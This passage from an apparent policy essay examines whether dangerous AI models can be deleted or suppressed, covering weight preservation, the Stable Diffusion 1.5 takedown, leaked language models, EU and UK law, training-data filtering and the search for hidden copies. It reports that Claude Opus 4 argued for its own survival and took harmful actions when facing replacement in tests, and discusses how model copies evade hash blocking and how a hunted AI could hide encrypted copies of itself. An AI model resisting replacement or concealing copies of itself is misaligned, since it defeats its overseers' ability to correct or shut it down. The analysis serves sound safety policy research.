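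His objection is much weaker when the model itself is the danger, because the order would then destroy the source of the harm. Rite Aid is the closest precedent, since the FTC objected in that case to what the system did to shoppers. The words "in whole or in part" would also help cover variants, but with the same risk of destroying far more than necessary. However, the FTC's orders rest on laws about unfair practices and children's privacy, and a regulator would probably need another legal basis to order the deletion of a dangerous model whose developer had broken no rule.

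### Whether to keep the weights

A developer that can destroy every copy of a model may have promised not to. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights costs little. Keeping old models running for the public costs much more, and that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic has kept at least one running, Claude Opus 3, which paying users could still access after it was retired on 5 January 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

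Anthropic gives four reasons for avoiding the permanent loss of a model. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models may also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which the company calls its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical options. A model may have less reason to resist replacement if it has learned that its weights will survive retirement.

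In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, applauded Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights and said it went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on a blog about digital minds, calls the promise a good precedent but finds the case for its direct benefits weaker than it first seems. Others think the promise falls short. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself, arguing that many models, particularly older versions of Claude, show a strong aversion to it.

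Häggström agrees that the four reasons together make a considerable case, and he takes the one about welfare seriously as a precaution. He rejects the argument from safety because, he says, a developer that has to choose its policies to avoid provoking a model should never have built that model. His main objection is that a model could prove extremely dangerous only after release, as in the case described earlier. He considers this plausible because tests before release are unreliable, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months. He thinks Anthropic should not keep its promise in that situation, and concludes that it should not have made the promise.

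The promise now has an exception. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, says the company will keep the weights "except in extreme cases", for example if the law required it to delete them. It also says Anthropic will try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. That could mean handing them to someone else, which would create another place from which a thief could take them.

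The exception partly answers Häggström's objection. It would let Anthropic obey a deletion order, but its only example is a legal duty, so the company would have to judge for itself whether a newly discovered danger was extreme enough to qualify. The exception also weakens the safety argument, because resistance would matter most in a model dangerous enough to qualify, and that model would have a reason to hide the ability that could get it deleted. Even so, Häggström seems right about the worst cases. If a model can help someone make biological weapons, being certain that nobody can steal it matters more than reassuring it.

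A reader who replied to Häggström proposed a middle course, in which the company would keep the weights offline in a maximum-security facility, let safety researchers study them there, and perhaps set a date for permanent deletion. This would still be suppression until the weights were deleted. The researchers might learn how the danger arose and how to recognise it in the next model. The developer could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people so that any three could restore it, which would prevent one careless or corrupt custodian from releasing the model.

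### How long a deletion lasts

Even a perfect deletion leaves the training data, the methods and the people who know them. Suppose that training a model to a given level of ability costs *C* today, and that better methods make training *g* times as efficient each year. After *t* years the cost is *C* ÷ *gᵗ*. It has fallen by a factor of *k* when *gᵗ* = *k*, which gives:

*t = ln k ÷ ln g*

Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which is within Barnett's range of 3 to 60.

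| Fall in training cost | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A 100-fold fall would bring a training run that costs $300 million down to $3 million, which many small companies could afford.

The formula leaves out several things that would shorten the wait. Chips are getting cheaper as methods improve. If a dollar also bought 40 per cent more computing each year, the 2.6 years in the table would fall to about 2.2. Someone with a surviving checkpoint or early version could skip much of the work, as could outsiders who had saved enough of the deleted model's outputs for distillation. Anthropic says it has cut the rate at which others distil its models by more than 90 per cent, but it can't take back the outputs they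 have already collected.

Other factors left out of this estimate would lengthen the delay. The developer may have kept its best methods secret, so other people would have to rediscover them. The cost of one training run doesn't include earlier failed experiments or the salaries of people who know how to do the work. Progress may also slow down, particularly if the discovery that made the company delete its model persuades governments to restrict research. The published estimates of *g* are based on general performance on benchmarks, so the cost of a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

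A second training run would not recreate the same weights, because training involves random choices and small differences grow. If the danger came from the model's general ability in biology or hacking, a new model of similar strength would very likely be dangerous too. A danger that came from an accident of training, such as an unusual tendency to deceive its operators, might not return. Deletion would be most durable in the second case, provided the developer worked out what had gone wrong and didn't repeat it.

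The table also applies only to people who have to wait for training to become cheaper. For a rival company that already has enough chips and money, *k* = 1 and the formula gives a wait of zero. Such a rival lacks only the know-how, which it may not take long to learn. If Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag holds for the dangerous ability, an open-weight model would soon have it too, and the deletion would have gained at most four months. That is enough time to fix many software flaws but not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

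## Image models that could not be withdrawn

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copies, but not the copies other people have downloaded. The companies behind Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures, faced this problem in 2023, when a researcher found a serious fault in the model's training data. The main download page for the affected version stayed up for another eight months, and removing it did not make the model hard to get.

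### From release to removal

In April 2022 OpenAI published a paper on DALL-E 2, an image generator that it ran on its own servers behind filters and a sign-up process. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew knew of no clear case of anyone getting it to produce particularly offensive images (*OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, 2022). But OpenAI's paper described much of the method, and little more than four months later the start-up Stability AI had a comparable model ready for the public.

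Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability first gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. It released them more widely on 22 August 2022, as planned, but somebody had leaked them a few days earlier, according to Casper and colleagues. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing", so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model at home.

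Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the model as a single file of "a few gigabytes", which takes minutes to download. The package included a safety classifier that checked each picture and removed unwanted ones, but users could adjust it or switch it off. The licence made users responsible for acting ethically and legally. It also gave them a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and share the model, so Stability had little legal basis for demanding it back from anyone who kept to the terms.

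That autumn Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, wrote in the thread *Legal issue(s)* that Stability had asked the site to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there was no breach, because version 1.5 continued work already released under an open licence, and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed and reserved the right to disable it later, but had not done so when Stability dropped the request. If Stability had won, it could have had the page removed, but people would still have had the copies they had already downloaded.

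In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a study for the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B linked to child sexual abuse material. LAION-5B is an index of more than five billion links to online images with their captions, and parts of it had been used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a tool that compares each image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The fingerprint changes little when an image is resized. He also searched for images similar to the matches and used classifiers to find further candidates. The search found many hundreds of known abuse images, along with new ones that outside organisations then verified. The researchers did not look at the material themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models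 Trained on Child Abuse*.

LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. The cleaned version helps people who train new models, but it doesn't change weights already trained. The child-safety organisation Thorn, in a case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), called version 1.5 a uniquely high risk because its training data contained abuse images, as well as explicit images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. A model may be able to combine the last two, in which case removing only the illegal images from the training data would not have made version 1.5 safe.

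Thiel advised anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. For the models, PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* describes the goal as making the older Stable Diffusion disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet". Thiel said that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", particularly versions without safeguards that people often used to make abuse images. He was proposing only to suppress the model, not to destroy every copy.

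Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why it was still there. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. It did not mention child abuse. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people had downloaded the model from that page more than 6 million times in the previous month, and that Civitai, another large model-sharing site, still offered it along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told the magazine that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

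Other people soon re-uploaded version 1.5. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put its downloads at more than 3 million a month around the start of 2025. In November 2025, a single re-upload was still being downloaded about 2.4 million times a month. More than a year after the model's removal, anyone could still get it from mainstream sites without special knowledge.

### How copies survive a takedown

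A takedown stops downloads from one source, but people who already have the file can run it offline, and the host can't tell whether they kept it. The number of downloads overstates the number of people who downloaded the model, because some software fetches it again each time a rented server starts. But even if only one in a thousand of the 6 million downloads in that last month left a lasting copy, that month alone added 6,000 copies, and destroying them would mean searching private machines.

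Anyone with a copy can upload it to another site, and Stable Diffusion's licence allows this. A host can block the file by computing a cryptographic hash of every upload, which is a short number calculated from the whole file, and rejecting any upload whose hash matches the banned file's. In practice, two different files never share a hash. The check takes little computation, but people can still upload the file to sites that don't run it.

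People can also share the file without a host. In a peer-to-peer system such as BitTorrent, software splits the file into pieces, and each person who downloads a piece passes it on to others. If an authority shuts down a website that lists the file, the people sharing it can still find one another. The file stays available as long as the people online together hold every piece.

Variants are harder to block than exact copies. Changing a single weight gives the file a completely different hash, and so does quantising the model or saving it in another format. Users also merge models by averaging their weights:

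*new weight = 0.7 × weight in model A + 0.3 × weight in model B*

The result contains most of model A, but its hash matches neither parent.

Another common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Suppose one layer of the model has a table of weights *W* with 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. LoRA trains two much thinner tables, *B* with 768 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 768 columns, and the adapted layer then uses:

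*W + BA*

The two thin tables hold 12,288 numbers, about 2 per cent as many as the original. A person can share them as a small separate file that contains none of the original weights, so comparing it with the banned model would reveal nothing. The add-on needs a base model to work, so destroying every copy of that base would make it useless. But anyone who has both can add *BA* to *W* and save the result as a complete new model.

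A host could look for a model's relatives by comparing weights, since a lightly trained variant's weights stay close to its parent's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists methods for tracing a model's heritage and for putting watermarks in its weights. According to the report, people can get round these methods with some effort, but the main barrier is getting model-sharing sites to use them. If the large sites did, they could probably catch most variants whose makers had not tried to disguise them. They would still have to decide how distant a relative to ban. Stable Diffusion's licence counts even a model trained on another model's output as a derivative, a definition that would cover many harmless models.

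### Counting the variants

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured the spread of model variants adapted to produce deepfakes (realistic fake pictures) of a particular person. People who upload models to Civitai can tag them, and the researchers found in an early check that almost all models tagged "Celebrity" were of this kind. They collected data on every model with that tag up to December 2024.

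Researchers found 34,439 models for generating images of particular people, which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. The models came from 2,804 users, one of whom uploaded 975, while about half uploaded just one each. Makers said that 20 pictures of a person were enough to train a model, and according to a video tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

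Uploaders write the tag themselves, so the researchers also hand-sorted 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open-weight image model. They left out little-used models and plain copies, and judged the rest by name and description.

| Variants examined | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| of which deepfakes | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux | 1,286 | 3,072 |
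| of which deepfakes | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96 per cent of the deepfake models depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of those women had consented. For ethical reasons they did not run the models, so the counts reflect what makers advertised rather than what each model could do. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers could not count models that people shared privately. Not all of the 34,439 descend from version 1.5, and a "Celebrity" model is not necessarily sexual. The figures show how quickly hobbyists can produce files that no list of banned originals would contain, but not how many variants survived the removal of version 1.5.

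### Two language models

Language models have leaked in the same way. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted the weights publicly on BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the files kept circulating. That July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which removed most of the reason to keep taking down copies of the original.

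Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM 2 in 2024. Its researchers deleted the model a few hours after publishing it because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The article concludes that nobody can effectively remove the model from the internet. Even a much larger file could have spread in those few hours.

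Meta was protecting a research product and Microsoft had missed a procedure, so neither company had much reason to take extreme measures. The two cases therefore don't show what a government could achieve if it believed lives were at stake.

### What the law can recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act now explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting back or disabling what customers already have. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

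These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with providers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and keeps stronger powers, such as recalls, for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

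A recall could work well for a closed model, but the provider of an open-weight model can do little beyond taking down its own page and asking other sites to take down theirs. A carmaker can recall a faulty car because each car is a single object and its owner usually wants it fixed, but someone who "returns" a model file can still keep a copy.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. For providers, the ban applies only if producing such images is the system's purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The ban gives authorities a stronger case against a site or company that offers such a tool, but it doesn't remove copies that people have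 already downloaded.

British law goes further by criminalising possession of the file. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People have a defence if they did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A site that stores users' files commits no offence if it was unaware of the content and promptly removes it on finding out, which gives hosts a strong reason to act on reports.

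Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but this offence did not take effect immediately. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions began on 29 June, and in late August the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed section 72 as awaiting a start date.

Once in force, the offence will cover variants trained on abuse images, but probably not an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The narrow wording is understandable, because banning the base model would criminalise a great many hobbyists, but it leaves the model used to make new variants legal. Police have to find a file before they can prosecute anyone for having it, so the main effect on private copies will probably be to frighten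 some owners into deleting them.

### Whether suppression is worth the trouble

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that nobody can roll back an open-weight release, but says that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. Most people get their models from a few well-known sites and won't look elsewhere. The institute adds that a developer can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Casper and colleagues thought that offensive image generators were probably inevitable, but that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time to prepare.

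The best evidence for this view is how hosts enforce their rules. Civitai bans realistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce them. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and removing 5 to 10 such models a month. Its rules on depicting adults were looser, and the researchers found thousands of deepfake models there. Hugging Face, which forbids content published without the consent of the people shown, had far fewer. Some of that gap may exist only because uploaders chose the more lenient site, and it was much narrower for Flux than for Stable Diffusion.

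After payment companies put pressure on Civitai, the site banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If Civitai removed at least the 34,439 models that the Oxford researchers had counted, at most about one in seven reappeared there. Keeping the other six out of seven off the main sites does some good, although some of them may have moved to places where nobody was counting.

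The monthly download figure for version 1.5 also fell by roughly 60 per cent, from more than 6 million before Runway removed it to about 2.4 million for one re-upload 15 months later. The removal may account for only part of the drop, since newer models were drawing users away and the later figure omits other copies. People were still downloading the three-year-old model millions of times a month, so image models fall out of use slowly even after better ones appear.

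A replacement also helps only if it is safer. Stability says it filtered the training data for its later versions, and a commenter in the 2022 thread predicted that such restrictions would lead fewer people to upgrade. Many users eventually moved on, but often to Flux. Uploads of deepfake models to Civitai jumped when Flux came out in August 2024, the same month Runway withdrew version 1.5. By December, 44 per cent of the Flux add-ons on the site were for making deepfakes. Harm from image generators in general has also kept growing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reports that the British charity found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the takedowns.

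Whether a partial success is good enough depends on the kind of harm. With image generators, the harm grows roughly in line with the number of people misusing them, so if takedowns stop 60 per cent of those people, they prevent something like 60 per cent of the harm. A model that helps people build biological weapons is different, because one success could be a catastrophe. Suppose that *n* people hold the model and want to misuse it, and that each independently has a probability *p* of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

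*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is half a per cent and *n* is 1,000, the chance is 99 per cent. Cutting *n* by 60 per cent, to 400, only lowers it to 87 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real reduction would probably be smaller, because a takedown mostly deters casual users, while the most determined people are the most likely to have kept a copy. Suppression is therefore a poor policy for a model that could cause mass deaths, though it is sensible for Stable Diffusion.

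### Leaving the knowledge out

Because a published model can't be recalled, much of the research on open-weight models has turned to what developers can do before release. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and training-data filtering among the most important measures. In a full-access audit, testers get the weights and try to retrain the model for harmful uses, as an attacker would, before the developer decides whether to publish. Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The usual alternative to filtering is to train the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but a few minutes of further training on a few dozen examples can undo that.

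Researchers from Oxford, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the Institute tested filtering on language models in 2025. They took biological weapons as their example and proceeded as follows:

1. A list of keywords flagged documents that might contain dangerous biology.
2. A machine-learning classifier helped to decide which of them to remove, and about 8 to 9 per cent of the training data went.
3. The team trained new models from scratch on the remaining data.
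4. They compared these with unfiltered models and with models protected by the best existing methods.
5. They then tried to put the missing knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology and bioweapons.

The filtered models did as well as the others on ordinary tests of common sense and science. They also withstood 10,000 steps of the hostile training on more than 300 million tokens, making filtering over ten times as effective as earlier defences, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. An attacker with more data and computing power could presumably still succeed, but would have to do much of the teaching that the developer had left out.

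Filtering would do less against deepfakes, because 20 pictures are enough to teach a filtered model what a person looks like. Removing explicit images from the training data should make sexual deepfakes harder to produce, though users can add such images back too. Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is extensive and hard to collect, as in virology. Even then, someone could put a dangerous paper in the prompt and ask the filtered model to help them understand it.

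A developer also has to decide before training which knowledge is dangerous. It can leave out much of virology and still have a product that most customers want, but it can't do the same for hacking, which depends on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming.

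## Finding hidden copies

Takedowns don't remove private copies, so an authority that wants to destroy every copy of a model has to find those as well. There may be thousands that hobbyists made openly, or one that a thief carefully hid. In either case it is hard to know when to stop searching, because finding no more copies doesn't prove that none are left.

### The odds of finding every copy

Suppose that *N* copies exist and that searchers have the same probability *p* of finding each one, independently of the others. The probability that they find all of them is:

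*pᴺ*

If searchers have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding every copy is 37 per cent for 100 copies and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding all 1,000, they could miss only one copy in 100,000 on average.

In practice, some copies are harder to find than others. The chance of finding them all is the product of the chances of finding each one, so it can never be higher than the smallest of those chances. If 999 people would hand over their copies when asked and one person has a copy that searchers have a 20 per cent chance of finding, the chance of finding every copy is at most 20 per cent. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the few people who would go to some trouble to keep a copy.

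The formula also fails when the same person hid all the copies, because the investigators' successes and failures are then linked, which makes them more likely to find every copy. Suppose a thief hid 100 copies in the same way. There is a 90 per cent chance that investigators work out the method, perhaps because the thief confesses or kept a list, and they then find each copy with probability 0.999. Otherwise they find each with probability 0.2. Their overall chance of finding any particular copy is about 92 per cent. If 100 people had each hidden one copy independently, that would give investigators a 0.02 per cent chance of finding them all, but with one thief the chance is 81 per cent. When they fail, they usually miss about 80 copies, but this is no worse for the purpose of destroying the model than missing one.

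Searchers also seldom know *N*. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods could help. Two teams search separately. If the first finds 80 copies and the second finds 60, with 48 on both lists, the second team has found 60 per cent of the first team's copies. If it has also found 60 per cent of all copies, there must be 100 in total. The teams have found 92 between them, so about eight remain. But this estimate is too low if both teams miss copies in the same kinds of place, such as a locked safe that neither can open.

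### What a failed search proves

A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that a hidden copy exists. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the search, meaning the probability that it would find the copy if there were one. The searchers can find nothing either because no copy exists, which has probability 1 − *q*, or because they missed one, which has probability *q*(1 − *s*). These add up to 1 − *qs*, so the probability that a copy exists after a failed search is:

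*q(1 − s) ÷ (1 − qs)*

| Probability before the search | After, if *s* = 0.5 | After, if *s* = 0.9 | After, if *s* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

If someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden copy exists, and a search they believe would find nine copies in ten finds nothing, they should still put the chance at about 9 per cent. A second search that is equally good but uses different methods would lower it to about 1 per cent if it also found nothing. Repeating the first search would add very little, because it would probably miss the same copy for the same reason.

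Estimating *s* is the hard part. A company could have some staff hide 100 dummy files and count how many the searchers find, but a determined thief would probably hide a file better than colleagues in an exercise. The sensitivity also has to cover everywhere a copy could be. If a company checks its own disks perfectly, but a hidden copy is just as likely to be somewhere else, *s* is only 0.5.

### Stored and running copies

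A model on an unplugged drive uses no power and sends no signals, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. If the holder has encrypted the model, it looks like random data to anyone without the key, and if the holder has split it between several places, no single piece contains the whole model. Drives fail, and unpowered flash memory can slowly lose its contents, but a careful holder will make a fresh copy every few years. Outsiders can't tell whether a neglected copy has decayed.

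A running copy is much easier to notice than a stored one because it occupies expensive chips, draws power, sends and receives data, and produces answers that other people may see. Only running copies can do immediate harm, so it makes sense for an authority with limited resources to look for them first. However, a stored copy can start running in the time it takes to load the file.

*Environments for killing AIs* (Reay, 2013) imagines a hunted AI that has broadcast an encrypted copy of itself into file-sharing networks, and compares its hunters to studio executives trying to eradicate a pirated film. The studio would have to purge the film from the computer of everyone who had downloaded it, not just find the listing that lets people download it. Reay points out that even the AI would not know where all its copies were, and wouldn't need to, as long as it had the keys to get one back. Some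 people might unknowingly hold a copy hidden in another file, and might refuse to admit to having that file if it was pirated software.

The comparison with films works better for storing a model than for running one. A film plays on any laptop, but Kimi K3 would not run usefully on home computers. Reay, who pictured an AI that could reassemble itself on hacked home computers, was writing long before today's large models. Films also have millions of fans, which makes them hard to eradicate but easy to find, since a studio's investigators can join the file-sharing network and see who is offering the film. A thief who keeps a single copy of a model and shares it with nobody is much harder to find.

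### What could give a copy away

Software can check a disk against a list of hashes, as hosts do to block banned uploads. Searchers can also hash a file in small blocks to recognise a fragment or a copy with a few altered sections. Cutting a 1 TB model into 4 MB blocks gives 250,000 hashes. The list takes up only 8 MB and nobody could rebuild the weights from it, so an authority could safely give it to every cloud company. But quantising or encrypting the model changes practically every block. File matching therefore mainly finds copies that nobody tried to disguise, on disks that the searchers are legally and technically able to read.

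Investigators can recognise a running model by its answers, because separately trained models assign different probabilities to the next word, especially after unusual prompts. Before deleting a dangerous model, its developer could record its responses to several hundred such prompts. Investigators could later put the same prompts to a suspicious online service and compare the answers without needing the original weights. Close agreement would be strong evidence that the service runs the same model or a closely related one. However, further training changes the answers, and a model distilled from the original might resemble it closely enough to cause a false alarm. The test also cannot detect a copy that someone runs in private, because investigators cannot send it prompts.

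Power and heat are good signs of large installations. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20 chips that could hold Kimi K3 would draw up to 14 kilowatts before cooling. A server with eight H100s, enough for a trillion-parameter model at four bits per weight, uses about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. Barnett suggests that satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records could help show whether a state has moved chips to secret sites. These methods seem realistic for finding thousands of chips but not eight, especially in a busy commercial data centre.

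Network traffic is most useful for finding a copy while somebody is moving the file. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size, so a terabyte leaving a research network for an unfamiliar address could stand out, while the same amount leaving a video service would not. If someone carries the file out on a drive, there is no traffic to detect. Once the model is running, its traffic may be tiny. Fifty tokens a second is around 200 bytes of text per second, about a fortieth of the data rate of an ordinary phone call. Barnett thinks internet providers could look for the data patterns of secret training spread over several sites, but accepts that competent adversaries might defeat this.

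Investigators can also look for a model using capabilities it isn't supposed to have. Reay lists this as one of three ways to watch an AI, along with reading its code and monitoring its traffic. If only one model in the world can carry out a certain kind of attack, and such an attack happens after that model is deleted, a copy has probably survived. This reasoning gets weaker as rival models catch up, which may take only months. It also depends on the holder using the copy for something visible, and by then the damage may be done.

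None of these methods would find an encrypted drive in a drawer. Investigators would have to depend on people, such as a colleague who saw the copying, a buyer who reports the seller, or a thief who wants a lighter sentence. Barnett recommends interviews and whistleblower protections at AI companies so that governments can track what models can do. These might also reveal a hidden copy, but only if somebody other than its holder knows about it.

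### Proving deletion to a rival

States have an additional problem, because a government that has deleted a model may need to convince another government that it did. Barnett argues that it could not do so with any existing method. His argument concerns a catastrophically dangerous model that one state has trained and others know about:

1. People can copy weights easily, and ordinary training already leaves many copies and checkpoints.
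2. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not settle the matter, because someone might extract the weights through a side channel. That means working them out from physical by-products of the computation, such as the power a chip uses.
3. The developer itself may want a secret copy, and it has much easier access to the hardware than any spy.
4. Other states therefore cannot verify that no copy remains, even if none does.

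The last step makes the problem difficult for an honest state. It can show inspectors empty disks, complete logs and staff who swear that they deleted everything, but a dishonest state with a copy on one drive in a vault could show them the same things. Because the state chooses what inspectors see, a rival may reasonably assume that their search has a low sensitivity, *s* in the earlier formula. If the rival initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the state has kept a copy and puts *s* at 0.2, an honest deletion lowers its suspicion only to 44 per cent. The rival then has a reason to keep its own copy as insurance, and the honest state, expecting this, has a reason not to delete.

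Barnett concludes that creating such a model should at least lead to monitoring of what the developer's chips run and surveillance for weights leaving its systems. But a copy could have left before the surveillance began. If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, authorities might be able to stop further spread, but it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had already passed the weights on. He thinks it would be far easier not to train the model at all.

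His argument is most convincing when inspectors arrive after the model has been trained. If a rival's inspectors had been in the data centre since before training started, and every disk was encrypted with a key that neither side could use alone, a cheat would have to extract trillions of weights through a side channel. That looks far harder than copying a file. But states would have to accept foreign inspectors before they knew whether the model would be dangerous.

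Barnett acknowledges that major powers may refuse such intrusive checks, particularly at military sites. He cites the START treaties as a hopeful precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their distrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles and bombers, which can't be duplicated overnight the way an AI model can.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

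South Africa was closer to the position of the honest state. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, then had to judge whether South Africa had built any others. Its inspectors had been examining the country's uranium since late 1991, after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the weapons no longer existed.

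South Africa's government let the inspectors go anywhere they asked. They interviewed people who had worked on the programme and visited its former buildings and the test shafts in the Kalahari desert. The most important evidence was the uranium. Each bomb had used roughly 55 kg of highly enriched uranium, all from one plant, and the inspectors used the plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have produced. The estimate was consistent with what South Africa had declared. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete or that the programme had not ended. It did not claim more because finding nothing did not prove that nothing was hidden, but it had good reason to think its search would probably have found anything that was.

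A government that deletes a model could, like South Africa, open its sites, hand over its records and let its engineers talk. South Africa's experience suggests that such openness makes a declaration more believable. But the government could not offer anything like the uranium accounts. Uranium can't be copied, so a hidden seventh bomb would have left a gap of tens of kilograms between what the plant made and what the inspectors could weigh. Copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing, so an inspector could account for every chip-hour of a training run and still not know whether someone had copied the result.

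Model weights are more like the weapons' blueprints. South Africa destroyed the blueprints before the announcement, but no measurement could have shown that an engineer hadn't kept a photocopy. The world could tolerate that uncertainty because a blueprint is useless without enriched uranium, which is hard to make and relatively easy to monitor. Weights also need equipment, but the chips that can run them are on sale and have many legitimate uses.

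### The forgotten smallpox vials

On 1 July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration scientist was clearing out a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, for a laboratory move and found a cardboard box containing vials labelled "variola", the virus that causes smallpox. The vials probably dated from the 1950s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found smallpox DNA in all six vials it tested and grew live virus from two.

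These vials should not have existed. The World Health Organization had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and since the mid-1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, were supposed to have samples of the virus. Other laboratories had destroyed theirs or sent them away. For about 30 years health officials believed that all the samples were accounted for, but they had missed the ones in a US government building.

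Forgotten weights could turn up in the same way. Nobody had hidden the vials, so there was no suspect to question and no motive to investigate, and the vials gave off no sign of their presence in cold storage. An old backup tape would give off no sign either. The vials were found only because of the move, which shows how long an error can last when nobody has a reason to look again.

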